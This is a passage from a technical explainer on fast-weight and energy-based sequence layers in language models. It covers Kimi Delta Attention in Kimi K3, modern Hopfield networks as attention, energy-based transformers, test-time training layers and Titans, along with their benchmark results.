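Alibaba uses Gated DeltaNet for the recurrent layers of its Qwen3.5 models, and Qwen3.5-4B has the same three-to-one mixture as Kimi Linear.

Moonshot AI announced *Kimi K3* in July 2026, and anyone can download its weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and accepts a million tokens of context. Its model card lists 93 sequence layers, 69 with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with MLA. SGLang estimates that the cache for a million tokens takes about 27 gigabytes on each accelerator, compared with about 105 if all 93 layers used MLA.

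K3 shows that a model at this scale can use the delta rule in most of its sequence layers and still compete near the top. Moonshot ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest proprietary models, and ahead of the others it tested. According to codepointer, the independent firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its general index, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5 and 51.1 for the next open model. These scores don't isolate the effect of the delta rule, because K3 differs from its rivals in many ways.

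Later releases have kept the rule. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares it with K3 layer by layer and finds that all 69 delta layers remain, while the 24 attention layers now use sparse attention. For each query, a trained selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions, and the layer attends only to those. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of the positions. Raschka also finds Kimi Delta Attention in GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai.

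### One gradient step inside Kimi K3

Each delta layer in K3 has 96 heads, and each head has its own memory, a 128 × 128 matrix. The whole model has 6,624 of these matrices, which hold about 108 million fast weights, or one for every 26,000 slow weights. According to SGLang, they take up about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight accelerators, however long the text is.

For every token, each head scales down the columns of its matrix, looks up the current key, and corrects the output by some fraction of the error. This correction is a gradient step that lowers half the squared distance between the value and the output, each a list of 128 numbers. The slow weights produce the value, the key, the gates and the step size. Over a million tokens, the model takes about 6.6 billion such steps without changing any slow weight.

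The head overwrites its matrix at every token, so earlier versions are lost unless the software has saved a copy. When a request ends, its working memory becomes free for other requests, and an unrelated text starts from an empty matrix.

Fast weights can outlast a request if they are saved. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. To avoid processing that text again each time, SGLang stores the matrices as they stood after the shared text and gives each new request a private copy to overwrite. The stored version holds only what the model would compute by processing the shared text again, and it never changes, so it can't carry anything from one user's continuation to another user.

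## Attention as a step down an energy function

A delta layer runs gradient descent on a matrix of fast weights. Softmax attention has no such matrix, because it keeps every key and value separately. But an attention operation can also be a gradient step if it adjusts the query. The step lowers an energy, which is a function of the network's activations. The idea comes from a family of memory models that goes back to 1982.

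### Hopfield networks, old and new

John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of d units, each either +1 or −1. Its weight matrix W is the sum of the outer products of each pattern with itself. This is the additive memory of linear attention, with every pattern serving as its own key and value. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy s and repeatedly sets one unit to the sign of its weighted input. No such change can raise the energy

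E(s) = −½ sᵀ W s

so the network moves downhill until no change helps, ideally at the stored pattern. Hopfield's 1984 version let the units take intermediate values. The classical network can hold about 0.138d random patterns if we accept small errors, or 138 patterns for a thousand units.

Apart from a constant factor, this energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and each stored pattern. In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with higher powers, which makes the best match stand out more and raises the capacity. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, used an exponential and allowed patterns to be any vectors. For stored patterns x₁ to x_N and a state q, their energy is, apart from constants,

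E(q) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · q) + ½‖q‖²

The first term is a smooth version of the negative of the largest dot product between q and a stored pattern, so it is low when q resembles at least one pattern. The inverse temperature β controls how sharply the best match dominates. The second term stops q from growing without limit.

Differentiating the logarithm gives a weighted average of the patterns, and the weights are those of a softmax:

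∇E(q) = q − Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ · q)

A gradient step of size 1 subtracts all of this from q, and the two copies of q cancel:

q_new = q − (q − Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ

This is softmax attention, with q as the query, the stored patterns as both keys and values, and β equal to 1/√d.

Unlike some gradient steps, this one can't overshoot. The log-sum-exp term of the energy curves downward, so its tangent at the current state q never lies below it. Replacing the term with that tangent gives a simple bowl that touches the energy at q and never lies below it. The bottom of the bowl is at Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, which is where the update lands, and the energy must fall at least as far as the bowl does. Ramsauer and colleagues use this argument to prove that repeated updates never raise the energy.

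### A retrieval, and where it can end

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), β is 10, and the query is (0.9, 0.1), a slightly damaged copy of the first pattern. The dot products are 0.9 and 0.62. After multiplication by 10 they differ by 2.8, so the softmax gives the first pattern a weight of about 0.943 and the second 0.057. The new state is

0.943 × (1, 0) + 0.057 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.98, 0.05)

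and the energy falls from −0.496 to −0.502. Further updates bring the state to rest at about (0.99, 0.02). It doesn't quite reach (1, 0), because the other pattern always keeps a little weight.

Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of resting point, or fixed point. The one in the example lies next to a single stored pattern. If we lower β to 1, the same query moves to a global fixed point at (0.8, 0.4), the average of the two patterns. Metastable states lie between these extremes and average over a group of similar patterns. We can produce one by adding a third pattern, (−1, 0), and setting β to 3. The query then settles near (0.79, 0.40), between the first two patterns, while a state that starts near (−1, 0) stays there.

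When a pattern is well separated from the others, one update brings the state very close to the fixed point. The number of random patterns that the network can store this way grows exponentially with the dimension, but slowly at first. With β = 1, patterns of length √(d − 1) and a 0.1% chance of failure, the formula guarantees only about 11 patterns in 75 dimensions, about 460 in 128 and about 4.7 million in 256. Unlike the classical network, this one has to keep each pattern in full, as attention does in its key-value cache.

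Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens each attention head in BERT, a 2018 language model, needs for its largest attention weights to add up to 0.9. Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of the tokens, which corresponds to the global average. Heads in the last layers mostly needed between 1/32 and 1/8 of them. The heads therefore mostly average over groups of tokens, and precise recall of one stored item is only part of what they do.

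### Does the energy fall in a real transformer?

The derivation assumes a simpler layer than the one in a language model. An ordinary attention layer takes only one step, uses a separate matrix to produce values, and passes its output to other layers with different weights.

Each step lowers the energy by itself, so the guarantee still holds if the layer stops after one step, though the layer may stop well short of a minimum. According to *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025), most existing forms of attention correspond to one step of plain gradient descent on some energy. Taking more steps can even make the result worse. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) analyzes a linear-attention layer that cleans up noisy inputs. One step moves the input toward the space spanned by the stored patterns, but repeated steps would shrink it toward zero, which has the lowest energy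 but is the wrong output.

Separate values break the guarantee. Suppose a layer computes the same softmax weights as in the example, but its value matrix flips every sign. The output is then (−0.98, −0.05), and the energy rises from −0.50 to 1.10. Ramsauer and colleagues treat the value matrix as a read-out that the layer applies after a valid Hopfield step. Attention can then still be described as a memory lookup, but the vector that reaches the next layer need not have a lower energy than the query.

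Even with suitable values, a stack of layers has no single energy function that decreases from one layer to the next. Each attention layer has its own projections and therefore its own energy, and the feed-forward layers and normalization in between can undo the previous step's decrease. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) therefore accepts that attention can be a modern Hopfield update but rejects the claim that a transformer is a Hopfield network.

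A transformer also adds the attention output to the token's representation instead of replacing it. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is still a gradient step of size 1, but on an energy without the ½‖q‖² term. This holds only if the key matrix is also used as the value matrix and the query matrix as the output matrix. Without the squared norm, the energy has no minimum, which is also a weakness of linear attention's dot-product objective.

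Xu and colleagues then trained language models with about a hundred million weights under these restrictions. The restricted layers could match standard Llama layers while using fewer weights. So ordinary attention isn't a descent step as it stands, but at this scale designers can turn it into one with little loss in performance.

### Building the guarantee in

In *Energy Transformer*, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023) derived the layer from an energy function. Their main example is filling in an image with half of its patches hidden. The energy has two parts. One is low when each patch's query matches the keys of a few other patches, and the other is low when each patch resembles one of the typical patches stored in the slow weights. The model applies a single block repeatedly, and each pass moves all the patches a small step down the total energy.

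In the modern Hopfield network, the stored patterns stay fixed while the query moves. In an image, every patch is both a query and a key, so the stored patterns move too, and the Hopfield proof no longer covers repeated updates. Differentiating the full energy gives two terms for each patch. The first is ordinary attention, in which the patch collects information from others. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, comes from the patch's role as a key for the others, and without it the energy could rise. This term doubles the computation in attention, but it lets Hoover and colleagues prove that the energy never rises, at least when the patches move continuously rather than in the finite steps the program actually takes.

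After 12 steps, the trained model fills in textures and edges well but sometimes misses larger structure, such as the second eye of a dog. In the early steps, attention contributes more than the stored patches, which sharpen the result later. Hoover and colleagues also tested the design on graphs, but not on language. It had the highest accuracy on seven of eight graph classification datasets.

Predicting text is harder to fit into this scheme, because every token's representation has to turn into that of the next token. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to this task by applying one block repeatedly, tying the value and output matrices to those for queries and keys, and restricting the matrix that scales each step. Even then, only the first token's energy is guaranteed to fall from the start, because it depends on no other token. A later token's energy depends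 on earlier tokens and can rise until those have settled. Dehmamy and colleagues trained working models on Shakespeare and on web text, but they note that the conditions for descent don't necessarily produce the best models.

### Descending a learned energy

In the designs so far, people wrote down the energy's formula. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, let a whole transformer compute it. The network reads a context x together with a candidate prediction ŷ and returns one number, E(x, ŷ), which should be low if the two fit together. In language modeling, the candidate is a probability distribution over the next token. It starts out random, and the model improves it by gradient descent:

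ŷ_new = ŷ − α ∇E(x, ŷ)

The gradient is taken with respect to the candidate, so the weights stay fixed during this process.

As with fast weights, the outer loop trains through these steps, here using the usual next-token loss on the final candidate. This favors an energy function where moving downhill leads from a random guess to the right token. The design doesn't guarantee that each step lowers the energy, and Gladstone and colleagues report that a badly chosen step size often makes training unstable.

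*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) separates two ways the model can use extra computation. More steps refine one candidate, while more random starts provide several candidates, from which the model picks the one with the lowest energy. Both depend on how well training has shaped the energy, and extra steps help only if lower energy still means a better prediction beyond the path that training used. Gladstone and colleagues measured this on text made of nested brackets, which differs greatly from the training text. Extra steps lowered perplexity by 7.2%, and adding a choice among candidates brought the gain to 18.7%. Their training method varies the step size at random. When they trained with a fixed step size instead, extra steps made perplexity 1.5% worse, and the combined gain shrank to 0.2%.

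The headline results compare these models with Transformer++, a standard modern transformer recipe:

- During training, performance improved up to 35% faster as Gladstone and colleagues increased data, model size or other resources. This is a difference in the slope of the curves, and it doesn't mean that the models were 35% better.
- On unfamiliar text, extra computation per token improved performance by up to 29%, while the ordinary transformer gained nothing.
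- In removing noise from images, the energy model beat a diffusion transformer, a common type of image generator, with 1% as many passes through the network.

An ordinary transformer couldn't have improved in the test that produced the 29% figure, because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Large language models use extra computation by writing out their reasoning before they answer, but the models in the study were too small to benefit from that.

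After identical training, the energy model was slightly worse on its training distribution, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4, but better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). This is some evidence that it generalizes better. However, the largest models had 800 million weights, and the claim that the approach would win at the scale of leading models is extrapolated from the curves of these smaller models. Each prediction also takes more computation, because the model has to compute gradients while it runs.

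Later results have been mixed. In *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) trained a small Energy-Based Transformer with 45 million weights and had it produce eight candidates. Choosing among them by the learned energy lowered perplexity from 44.189 to 44.180, a gain of 0.02%. Averaging them lowered it further, to 44.147. A Hopfield-style energy reached 43.419, but it had extra information because it was built from continuations seen in the training text and earlier in the document. Gladstone and colleagues had found gains of 10% to 14% from choosing among five candidates, and these gains grew with training, so Zhao and Tang's model may have been too small or trained too briefly. Their result still shows that a learned energy can be almost useless for ranking predictions even when it helps the network produce them.

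*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the descent to a hidden vector, adjusting it to lower a learned energy. An ordinary output layer then uses the vector to predict the next token. Pu and colleagues trained models with 268 million to 1.03 billion weights. Trained on web text from the DCLM collection, the largest averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary transformer trained on the same amount of text. The smallest models gained less, and on one of the three training collections they did slightly worse than ordinary transformers. The energy model also does more computation per token, so these results show better use of data but not necessarily of computing power. Pu and colleagues couldn't train much larger models because common software for splitting a model across several processors doesn't yet handle gradients of gradients efficiently.

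During training, their models take only one descent step, from a random starting vector and with a step size of 300. The training loss depends only on the next-token prediction, so training doesn't require that step to lower the energy. The gains may therefore come from the extra computation and the form of the layer, and we can't determine from the scores whether minimization contributed.

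## Test-time training layers: a hidden state that is itself a model

A delta layer trains a single matrix, which is about the simplest model there is. In 2024, Sun and colleagues generalized this to a layer whose state can be the weights of any model f, still trained by gradient steps on the squared error between f(kₜ) and vₜ. They reasoned that ordinary training already compresses an enormous amount of text into a language model's weights, so a small model's weights might hold a long document in the same way.

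In the two-key example, a linear memory that gets both keys right has to return 1.75 for a third key, (0, 1). A small network with a nonlinear function between its layers can return any value for that key, so the limit of d associations no longer applies. However, a few gradient steps may not find the right weights.

### From rotated photographs to a learned task

The name "test-time training" is older than these layers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* for a method meant to help image classifiers handle pictures unlike their training data, such as noisy or blurred ones. They trained a network to name the object in a picture and to tell whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with both tasks sharing the network's early layers. A new picture comes without an object label,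 but rotating it by a known angle provides a label for the rotation task. Before classifying each new picture, they therefore updated the network with ten gradient steps on the rotation task, using altered copies of that picture, and they discarded the changes afterward. An online version took one step per picture and kept the changes for the next one.

On one set of video frames, this raised average accuracy from 42.4% to 45.2%. Accuracy on dogs rose from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. The paper's explanation is that rotation is a less meaningful task for airplanes. The method thus depended on a self-supervised task that suited the main one, and researchers had to find such tasks by trial and error.

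In a 2023 precursor to the text layers, Sun and colleagues let the outer loop learn the task instead, and treated each image as a training set with its patches as the examples. On ImageNet, with 196 patches per image, a classifier with a linear inner model reached 72.8% accuracy. Linear attention, which is mathematically equivalent, reached 73.0%. Using a small neural network as the inner model raised accuracy to 74.6% but took about one and a half times as much computation. Softmax attention had the highest accuracy, at 76.5%.

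### What designers fix and what training chooses

The text layers start from a simple reconstruction task. The layer corrupts a token's representation xₜ, and f has to restore the original. Sun and colleagues then replaced the handmade parts of this task with trained ones. The corrupted version became θ_K xₜ, a projection onto fewer dimensions, which serves as the key. The target became another projection, θ_V xₜ, because not everything in a token may be worth remembering. This gives the inner objective

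ℓ(W; xₜ) = ‖f(θ_K xₜ; W) − θ_V xₜ‖²

A third projection, θ_Q xₜ, produces the query. To set the step size for each token, the outer loop learns a vector θ_lr:

ηₜ = η_base σ(θ_lr · xₜ)

The function σ squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1, so η_base is the largest step the layer can take.

| Part of the layer | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and size of f | Designers |
| Form of the loss (squared error) | Designers |
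| Update rule (gradient descent), number of tokens per update, largest step | Designers |
| Inputs and targets for f (θ_K, θ_V) | Ordinary training |
| Queries (θ_Q) | Ordinary training |
| Starting weights W₀ | Ordinary training |
| Step size for each token, up to the maximum | Ordinary training, through θ_lr |
| Fast weights after the start | The inner loop, from the text |

Training has a lot of freedom within this frame. It could nearly switch the inner loop off, either by pushing the step sizes toward zero or by choosing targets that W₀ already produces. It can't replace the squared error with another kind of objective. But xₜ comes from earlier layers, so the targets can contain anything those layers have computed from the text so far. (Some later designs use next-token prediction itself as the inner objective, which leaves training less say over the targets.)

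Sun and colleagues built two versions. TTT-Linear uses a matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron, here a network with two layers:

TTT-Linear: f(x) = x + LN(W x)

TTT-MLP: f(x) = x + LN(W₂ GELU(W₁ x))

GELU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. Layer normalization (LN) rescales the result to a standard size, and adding x back makes training more stable. The MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. With 64 dimensions per head, TTT-Linear has 4,096 fast weights in each head and TTT-MLP has 32,768. In the largest models, which have 1.3 billion weights, the totals are about 3 million and 25 million.

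### Sixteen tokens at a time

DeltaNet's exact method for taking many steps at once works only because its memory is a plain matrix. Sun and colleagues needed a method that also covers neural networks, so they changed the algorithm. They cut the text into mini-batches and compute every gradient in a mini-batch using W*, the fast weights as they stood when it began:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(W*; xₜ)

The gradients no longer depend on each other, so the hardware can compute them all at once.

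The two-key example shows the drawback of mini-batches. Suppose f is a plain matrix that starts at zero, and the step size makes a single update exact. If the layer updates one token at a time, it reaches (1.84, 1.12), as under the delta rule. If both tokens fall into one mini-batch, the layer computes both errors against an empty memory and reaches (2.2, 1.6), the result of plain addition. The layer corrects for what earlier mini-batches wrote, but within a mini-batch it only adds. Smaller mini-batches gave better predictions and larger ones ran faster, up to a point. Sun and colleagues settled on 16 tokens per mini-batch.

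Even then, a direct implementation would write out a separate 64 × 64 gradient for every token. The *dual form* avoids this. For a plain matrix, we can insert the sum of the steps into the read-out:

yₜ = W* qₜ − Σₛ ηₛ eₛ (kₛ · qₜ), where eₛ = 2(W* kₛ − vₛ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the mini-batch up to t. The layer needs only the errors and the overlaps between keys and queries, both of which it can compute with matrix multiplications. The output is unchanged, and a longer version of the derivation covers neural networks. On Google's TPU chips, the dual form made training more than five times as fast.

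### Linear attention at one end, DeltaNet at the other

The size of the mini-batch also links these layers to older designs. When f is a plain matrix, W₀ is zero and the whole text forms one mini-batch, the layer computes every error with an empty memory. Sun and colleagues prove that with a step size of ½, the layer is then exactly linear attention. At the other extreme, with one token per mini-batch and without the normalization and the added x, TTT-Linear is DeltaNet.

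They also fit softmax attention into the framework by allowing a "learner" that stores all its examples and returns a weighted average of them. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this learner doesn't solve an optimization problem, so the label "test-time training" doesn't by itself show that a layer optimizes anything.

To find out which parts mattered, Sun and colleagues started from linear attention in a model with 125 million weights and changed one thing at a time. The equivalent TTT layer had the same perplexity as linear attention, 15.23. A learned W₀ raised this slightly to 15.27, but the later versions didn't train stably without it. Adding normalization and the residual x lowered perplexity to 14.05. The largest gain came from replacing a single mini-batch of 2,048 tokens with mini-batches of 16, which lowered it to 12.35. With smaller mini-batches, the layer measures its errors against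 a memory that has already learned from earlier text, as DeltaNet had done in 2021. Learned step sizes lowered perplexity to 11.99. Placing the layer in a block modeled on Mamba, a popular recurrent design, lowered it to 11.09. This block mixes neighboring tokens before they reach the layer.

### The fall in inner loss

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the inner loop lowers its own objective. They used a model with 125 million weights that took one step per token, and averaged the inner loss over test texts of 2,048 tokens. In the first three layers, a single step lowered the loss on the current token, though never to zero. Any gradient step that isn't too large should lower this loss. The loss with the updated weights also fell further below the loss with W₀ as the text went on, which is more informative because it suggests that the fast weights build up something useful for later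 tokens.

In the middle layers, all the losses rose over the course of the text because later tokens had longer vectors. The gap in loss between the updated and starting weights still widened, but longer vectors could account for part of that. The inner loop evidently reduces its loss, but *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) disputes that the layer therefore works as a memory.

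### Past 16,000 tokens

The main experiments compared TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP with a transformer and Mamba, using models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer did about equally well for the same training computation, and TTT-MLP did slightly worse at the larger compute budgets. With 8,000 tokens, both TTT layers clearly beat Mamba. The transformer's perplexity was good at every model size, but it needed more computation to reach it.

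Tokens late in a text should be easier to predict, because the model has more context. In book excerpts of 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while those of the transformer and both TTT layers kept improving to the end. With equal training compute, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear in short contexts but better in long ones, as we would expect given its larger memory.

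This result shows that a fixed-size state can keep making use of a long text. TTT-Linear managed this too, so the result doesn't show that the state has to be a neural network. The advantage over Mamba may have come mostly from error correction, since Mamba never corrects its writes and the experiments didn't include DeltaNet, which does.

Dalal, Koceja and colleagues (2025), in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training*, made the missing comparison on much longer inputs. They started from CogVideo-X 5B, a model that generates three-second clips, and wanted to generate one-minute cartoons with a plot, each more than 300,000 tokens long. They limited attention to three-second segments and added TTT-MLP layers that run across the whole video, once forward and once backward. A learned gate kept the new layers' influence small at first so they wouldn't ruin the existing model's output.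 They trained on 81 episodes of *Tom and Jerry*, about seven hours of video, with written descriptions of every segment. Training took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 H100 accelerators.

Human evaluators then compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them. TTT-MLP received an Elo score of 1,033, compared with 999 for sliding-window attention, 991 for Gated DeltaNet and 978 for Mamba2. Its 34-point lead over sliding-window attention corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. The lead was largest for natural motion and consistency over time. But TTT-MLP's network memory beat Gated DeltaNet's matrix memory only on these longer videos. In an earlier round with 18-second videos, or about 100,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet had beaten TTT-MLP by 28 points.

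All the methods produced visible faults. In TTT-MLP's videos, a piece of cheese hovers in mid-air and boxes change shape between segments. TTT-MLP also took 1.4 times as long as Gated DeltaNet to generate a video and 2.1 times as long to train.

### Why small steps waste the hardware

On TPUs, with 2,000 tokens of context, TTT-Linear took 0.27 seconds per training step, compared with 0.30 for the transformer. TTT-MLP ran much more slowly than one would expect from its number of arithmetic operations.

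Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, explain this with a short calculation. To multiply a fast-weight matrix of width h by b tokens, the chip performs 2h²b operations and moves 2h² + 4hb bytes, so for each byte it moves it performs

hb / (h + 2b)

operations. With a width of 64 and mini-batches of 16, this is about 11. An H100 can perform about 290 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. Zhang and colleagues report that TTT layers often use less than 5% of a chip's peak speed. With a width of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, the figure rises to about 410 operations per byte, enough to keep the chip busy.

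Their design, large-chunk test-time training (LaCT), therefore updates the fast weights only once per chunk of 2,048 to a million tokens. It adds up the losses of all tokens in the chunk, each weighted by its learned step size, and computes one gradient. This raised utilization to up to 70% on Nvidia's older A100 without custom low-level code. It also made much larger memories practical. In the largest version, fast weights make up 40% of the model's weights, whereas Kimi K3 has one fast weight for every 26,000 slow ones. According to *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), LaCT's fast weights still return to their learned starting values between sequences.

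Because updates are rare, each one can be more elaborate. LaCT performed best with Muon, an optimizer also used in ordinary training. Any gradient matrix can be written as U S Vᵀ, where S holds the gradient's strengths along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon replaces the gradient with approximately U Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. The layer then rescales the fast weights to a fixed length.

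LaCT also changes the inner objective to −f(kᵢ) · vᵢ, the dot-product objective of linear attention, but avoids two of its weaknesses. The rescaling keeps the weights from growing without bound, and because f is a nonlinear network with three matrices, the gradient depends on what the memory already stores.

When a layer processes text in large chunks, it cannot update its weights on a chunk before applying them to that chunk's queries, because early tokens would then receive information about later ones. It therefore applies the weights first and updates them afterwards, so the fast weights it uses contain no information about the current chunk. Sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens, provides that information instead.

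Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 760 million and 3 billion weights on texts of 32,768 tokens. LaCT predicted late tokens better than DeltaNet and retrieved facts more accurately, even though DeltaNet had the same window attention. But LaCT's state was 18 times as large as DeltaNet's. LaCT did worse than gated linear attention, another recurrent design, when the two had states of the same size and LaCT's was a plain matrix. Large chunks alone seem to hurt performance on text, but they help because they allow a large nonlinear memory.

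Large chunks suit images better, because a set of photographs has no inherent order. In one task, the model receives images of an object from several angles and must generate a view from a new one. LaCT's images were about as good as those of a model with full attention, and it processed 48 photographs in 1.4 seconds instead of 16.1. Zhang and colleagues also used LaCT to adapt a video generator with 14 billion weights. A later design, *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), uses existing feed-forward blocks in a language model as the fast weights instead of adding a separate memory.

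### Later tests of chunks and depth

*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that LaCT works poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. The experiments used models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and tested whether they could find a fact hidden in texts of that length and longer. LaCT found the fact every time at 2,000 tokens but only 3% of the time at 16,000, and its prediction loss rose sharply as soon as texts exceeded the training length. The paper's design still computes all gradients at the start of a chunk, but it gives each token its own step size, momentum and rate of forgetting. It found the fact 93.6% of the time at 16,000 tokens. Averaging the momentum and forgetting within each chunk reduced its accuracy at 8,000 tokens from 95.4% to 6.8%. On retrieval from real documents, the new design scored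 43.6% and LaCT 36.7%, both well below an ordinary transformer's 53.3%.

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular TTT*, varied the parts of the inner loop separately. Squared error and the dot product worked equally well, with validation losses of 3.0380 and 3.0383 in models with 160 million weights. Adding a nonlinear function after a single matrix lowered the loss slightly, to 3.0205. Using two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, similar to TTT-MLP, raised it to 3.1240.

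Their explanation is that many pairs of matrices can represent the same memory, and a gradient step affects each pair differently. For example, if a memory multiplies its input by w₁w₂, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply it by 1. For a small step, the change in the product is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The outer loop therefore has to find both a good memory and a good way to split it into two matrices.

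This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that TTT-MLP had lower perplexity than TTT-Linear at every model size, and with Zhang and colleagues' finding that nonlinear fast weights were consistently better than linear ones. But Tang and colleagues tested depth only on texts of 2,000 tokens, and a network memory has its clearest advantage on much longer inputs.

They then trained their best designs on 100 billion tokens. At 1.45 billion weights, the strongest used a plain matrix, the dot-product objective and a forget gate, which makes it essentially gated linear attention. It averaged 56.4% on multiple-choice tests, compared with 56.3% for Gated DeltaNet. On tests of finding information in a text, it averaged 33.0%, compared with 37.0% for Gated DeltaNet and 65.2% for a transformer of the same size. Squared error may have had no advantage here because of the mini-batch size. With 256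 tokens in each mini-batch, the layer computes many of its errors using weights that are more than a hundred tokens out of date.

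## Titans and Hope: learned memories with their own optimizers

The TTT layers of 2024 train their fast weights by plain gradient descent. Engineers training a whole network usually add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and weight decay. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) add both to the layer in *Titans*. Their group at Google Research then developed Atlas, which has a stronger inner optimizer, and Hope, in which the fast weights also determine how they will change next.

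### What "surprise" means in Titans

The Titans memory is a small neural network that maps keys to values, with the same squared-error objective as in TTT layers. Each token changes it in two steps:

Sₜ = μₜ Sₜ₋₁ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ)

Wₜ = (1 − αₜ) Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change that the layer makes to W. It combines a fraction μₜ of the previous change with a new gradient step of size ηₜ. The weight decay, αₜ, is the fraction of the old memory that the layer forgets. The slow weights compute μₜ, ηₜ and αₜ from the current token. If μₜ is zero and the memory is a plain matrix, the update rule is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, except that Gated DeltaNet measures its error after forgetting rather than before.

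Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because people better remember events that violate their expectations. For a matrix memory, the gradient is proportional to the retrieval error times the key, so a token is surprising if the memory returns the wrong value for its key. This is different from being hard to predict, since a word that the language model predicts easily can still produce a large gradient if the memory holds nothing useful under its key.

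Titans calls the momentum term "past surprise", on the reasoning that a startling event holds our attention, so we also remember what comes right after it. But Sₜ₋₁ consists of earlier corrections, so momentum repeats earlier writes in fading amounts and doesn't write the new token more strongly. In the two-key example with μ = 0.5, the second update adds half of the first write again and gives W = (2.34, 1.12). Reading with k₂ then returns 2.3 instead of 2, and reading with k₁ returns 2.34, which is worse than plain addition. Training can keep μ near zero where repetition hurts, and repetition may help where small steps leave a write incomplete.

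Momentum helped in the paper's tests. Removing it raised perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0 and lowered accuracy on a long-context task from 92.7% to 87.1%. Removing the forgetting or replacing the network with a matrix had a similar effect. But removing a small convolution that mixes neighboring tokens raised perplexity almost as much, to 28.7, and the convolution isn't part of the inner optimizer. Later evidence on momentum is limited. *Decision Titan* (2026), which uses a similar memory in reinforcement learning from recorded behavior, averages five runs with momentum but only two without it, one of them under-trained.

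### Three ways to add attention

Behrouz and colleagues treat attention as a precise short-term memory and the network as a long-term one. They combine the two in three ways:

- In *memory as context*, the layer cuts the text into segments and uses the current segment to query the memory. Attention then processes the segment together with what the memory returned, and its output updates the memory.
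- In *memory as gate*, the memory and a sliding-window attention layer process the text side by side, and the layer uses one output to scale the other.
- In *memory as layer*, the memory processes the text first and passes its output to sliding-window attention. Most other hybrid models stack their layers this way.

All three also put a few trained vectors in front of the text. Behrouz and colleagues call these "persistent memory", but they are ordinary slow weights that don't change while the model runs.

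### The Titans results and their baselines

Behrouz and colleagues trained the paper's largest models, which had 760 million weights, on 30 billion tokens. The memory without attention reached a perplexity of 20.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet and 25.2 for a transformer. It averaged about 51.6% on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning, compared with 49.7% for Gated DeltaNet and 48.7% for the transformer. The context and gate versions both averaged 52.5%.

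The differences were much larger when the model had to find a number hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, four times the training length. The memory alone found it 80.2% of the time and the context version 97.4%, compared with 4.4% for TTT and 5.4% for DeltaNet. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through a very long text, a Titans model beat GPT-4, though it had the advantage of being fine-tuned on the task and GPT-4 did not. The Titans model kept working beyond two million tokens.

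Some of the comparisons deserve caution. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who developed the competing model MesaNet, object that using one learning rate for all models biases such comparisons. A rate that suits one design may be too high or too low for another. The Titans paper gives a single rate, 0.0004, for its language models. Its table also contains a miscalculated average for TTT at 760 million weights. The listed figure is 47.3%, near the bottom, but the eight scores in that row average 49.4%, close to Gated DeltaNet's average. The papers on Atlas and Hope repeat the wrong figure.

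Independent tests have been small. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the context version without official code, filling in several details that the original paper leaves open. When guessing hidden words in news articles, the rebuilt model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.0431, compared with 0.0420 for an ordinary transformer and 0.0399 for the same model without the memory. In movie recommendation, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but a standard model scored 0.45. The sequences had at most 512 tokens, and the memory mainly made up for what the model lost by processing them in chunks.

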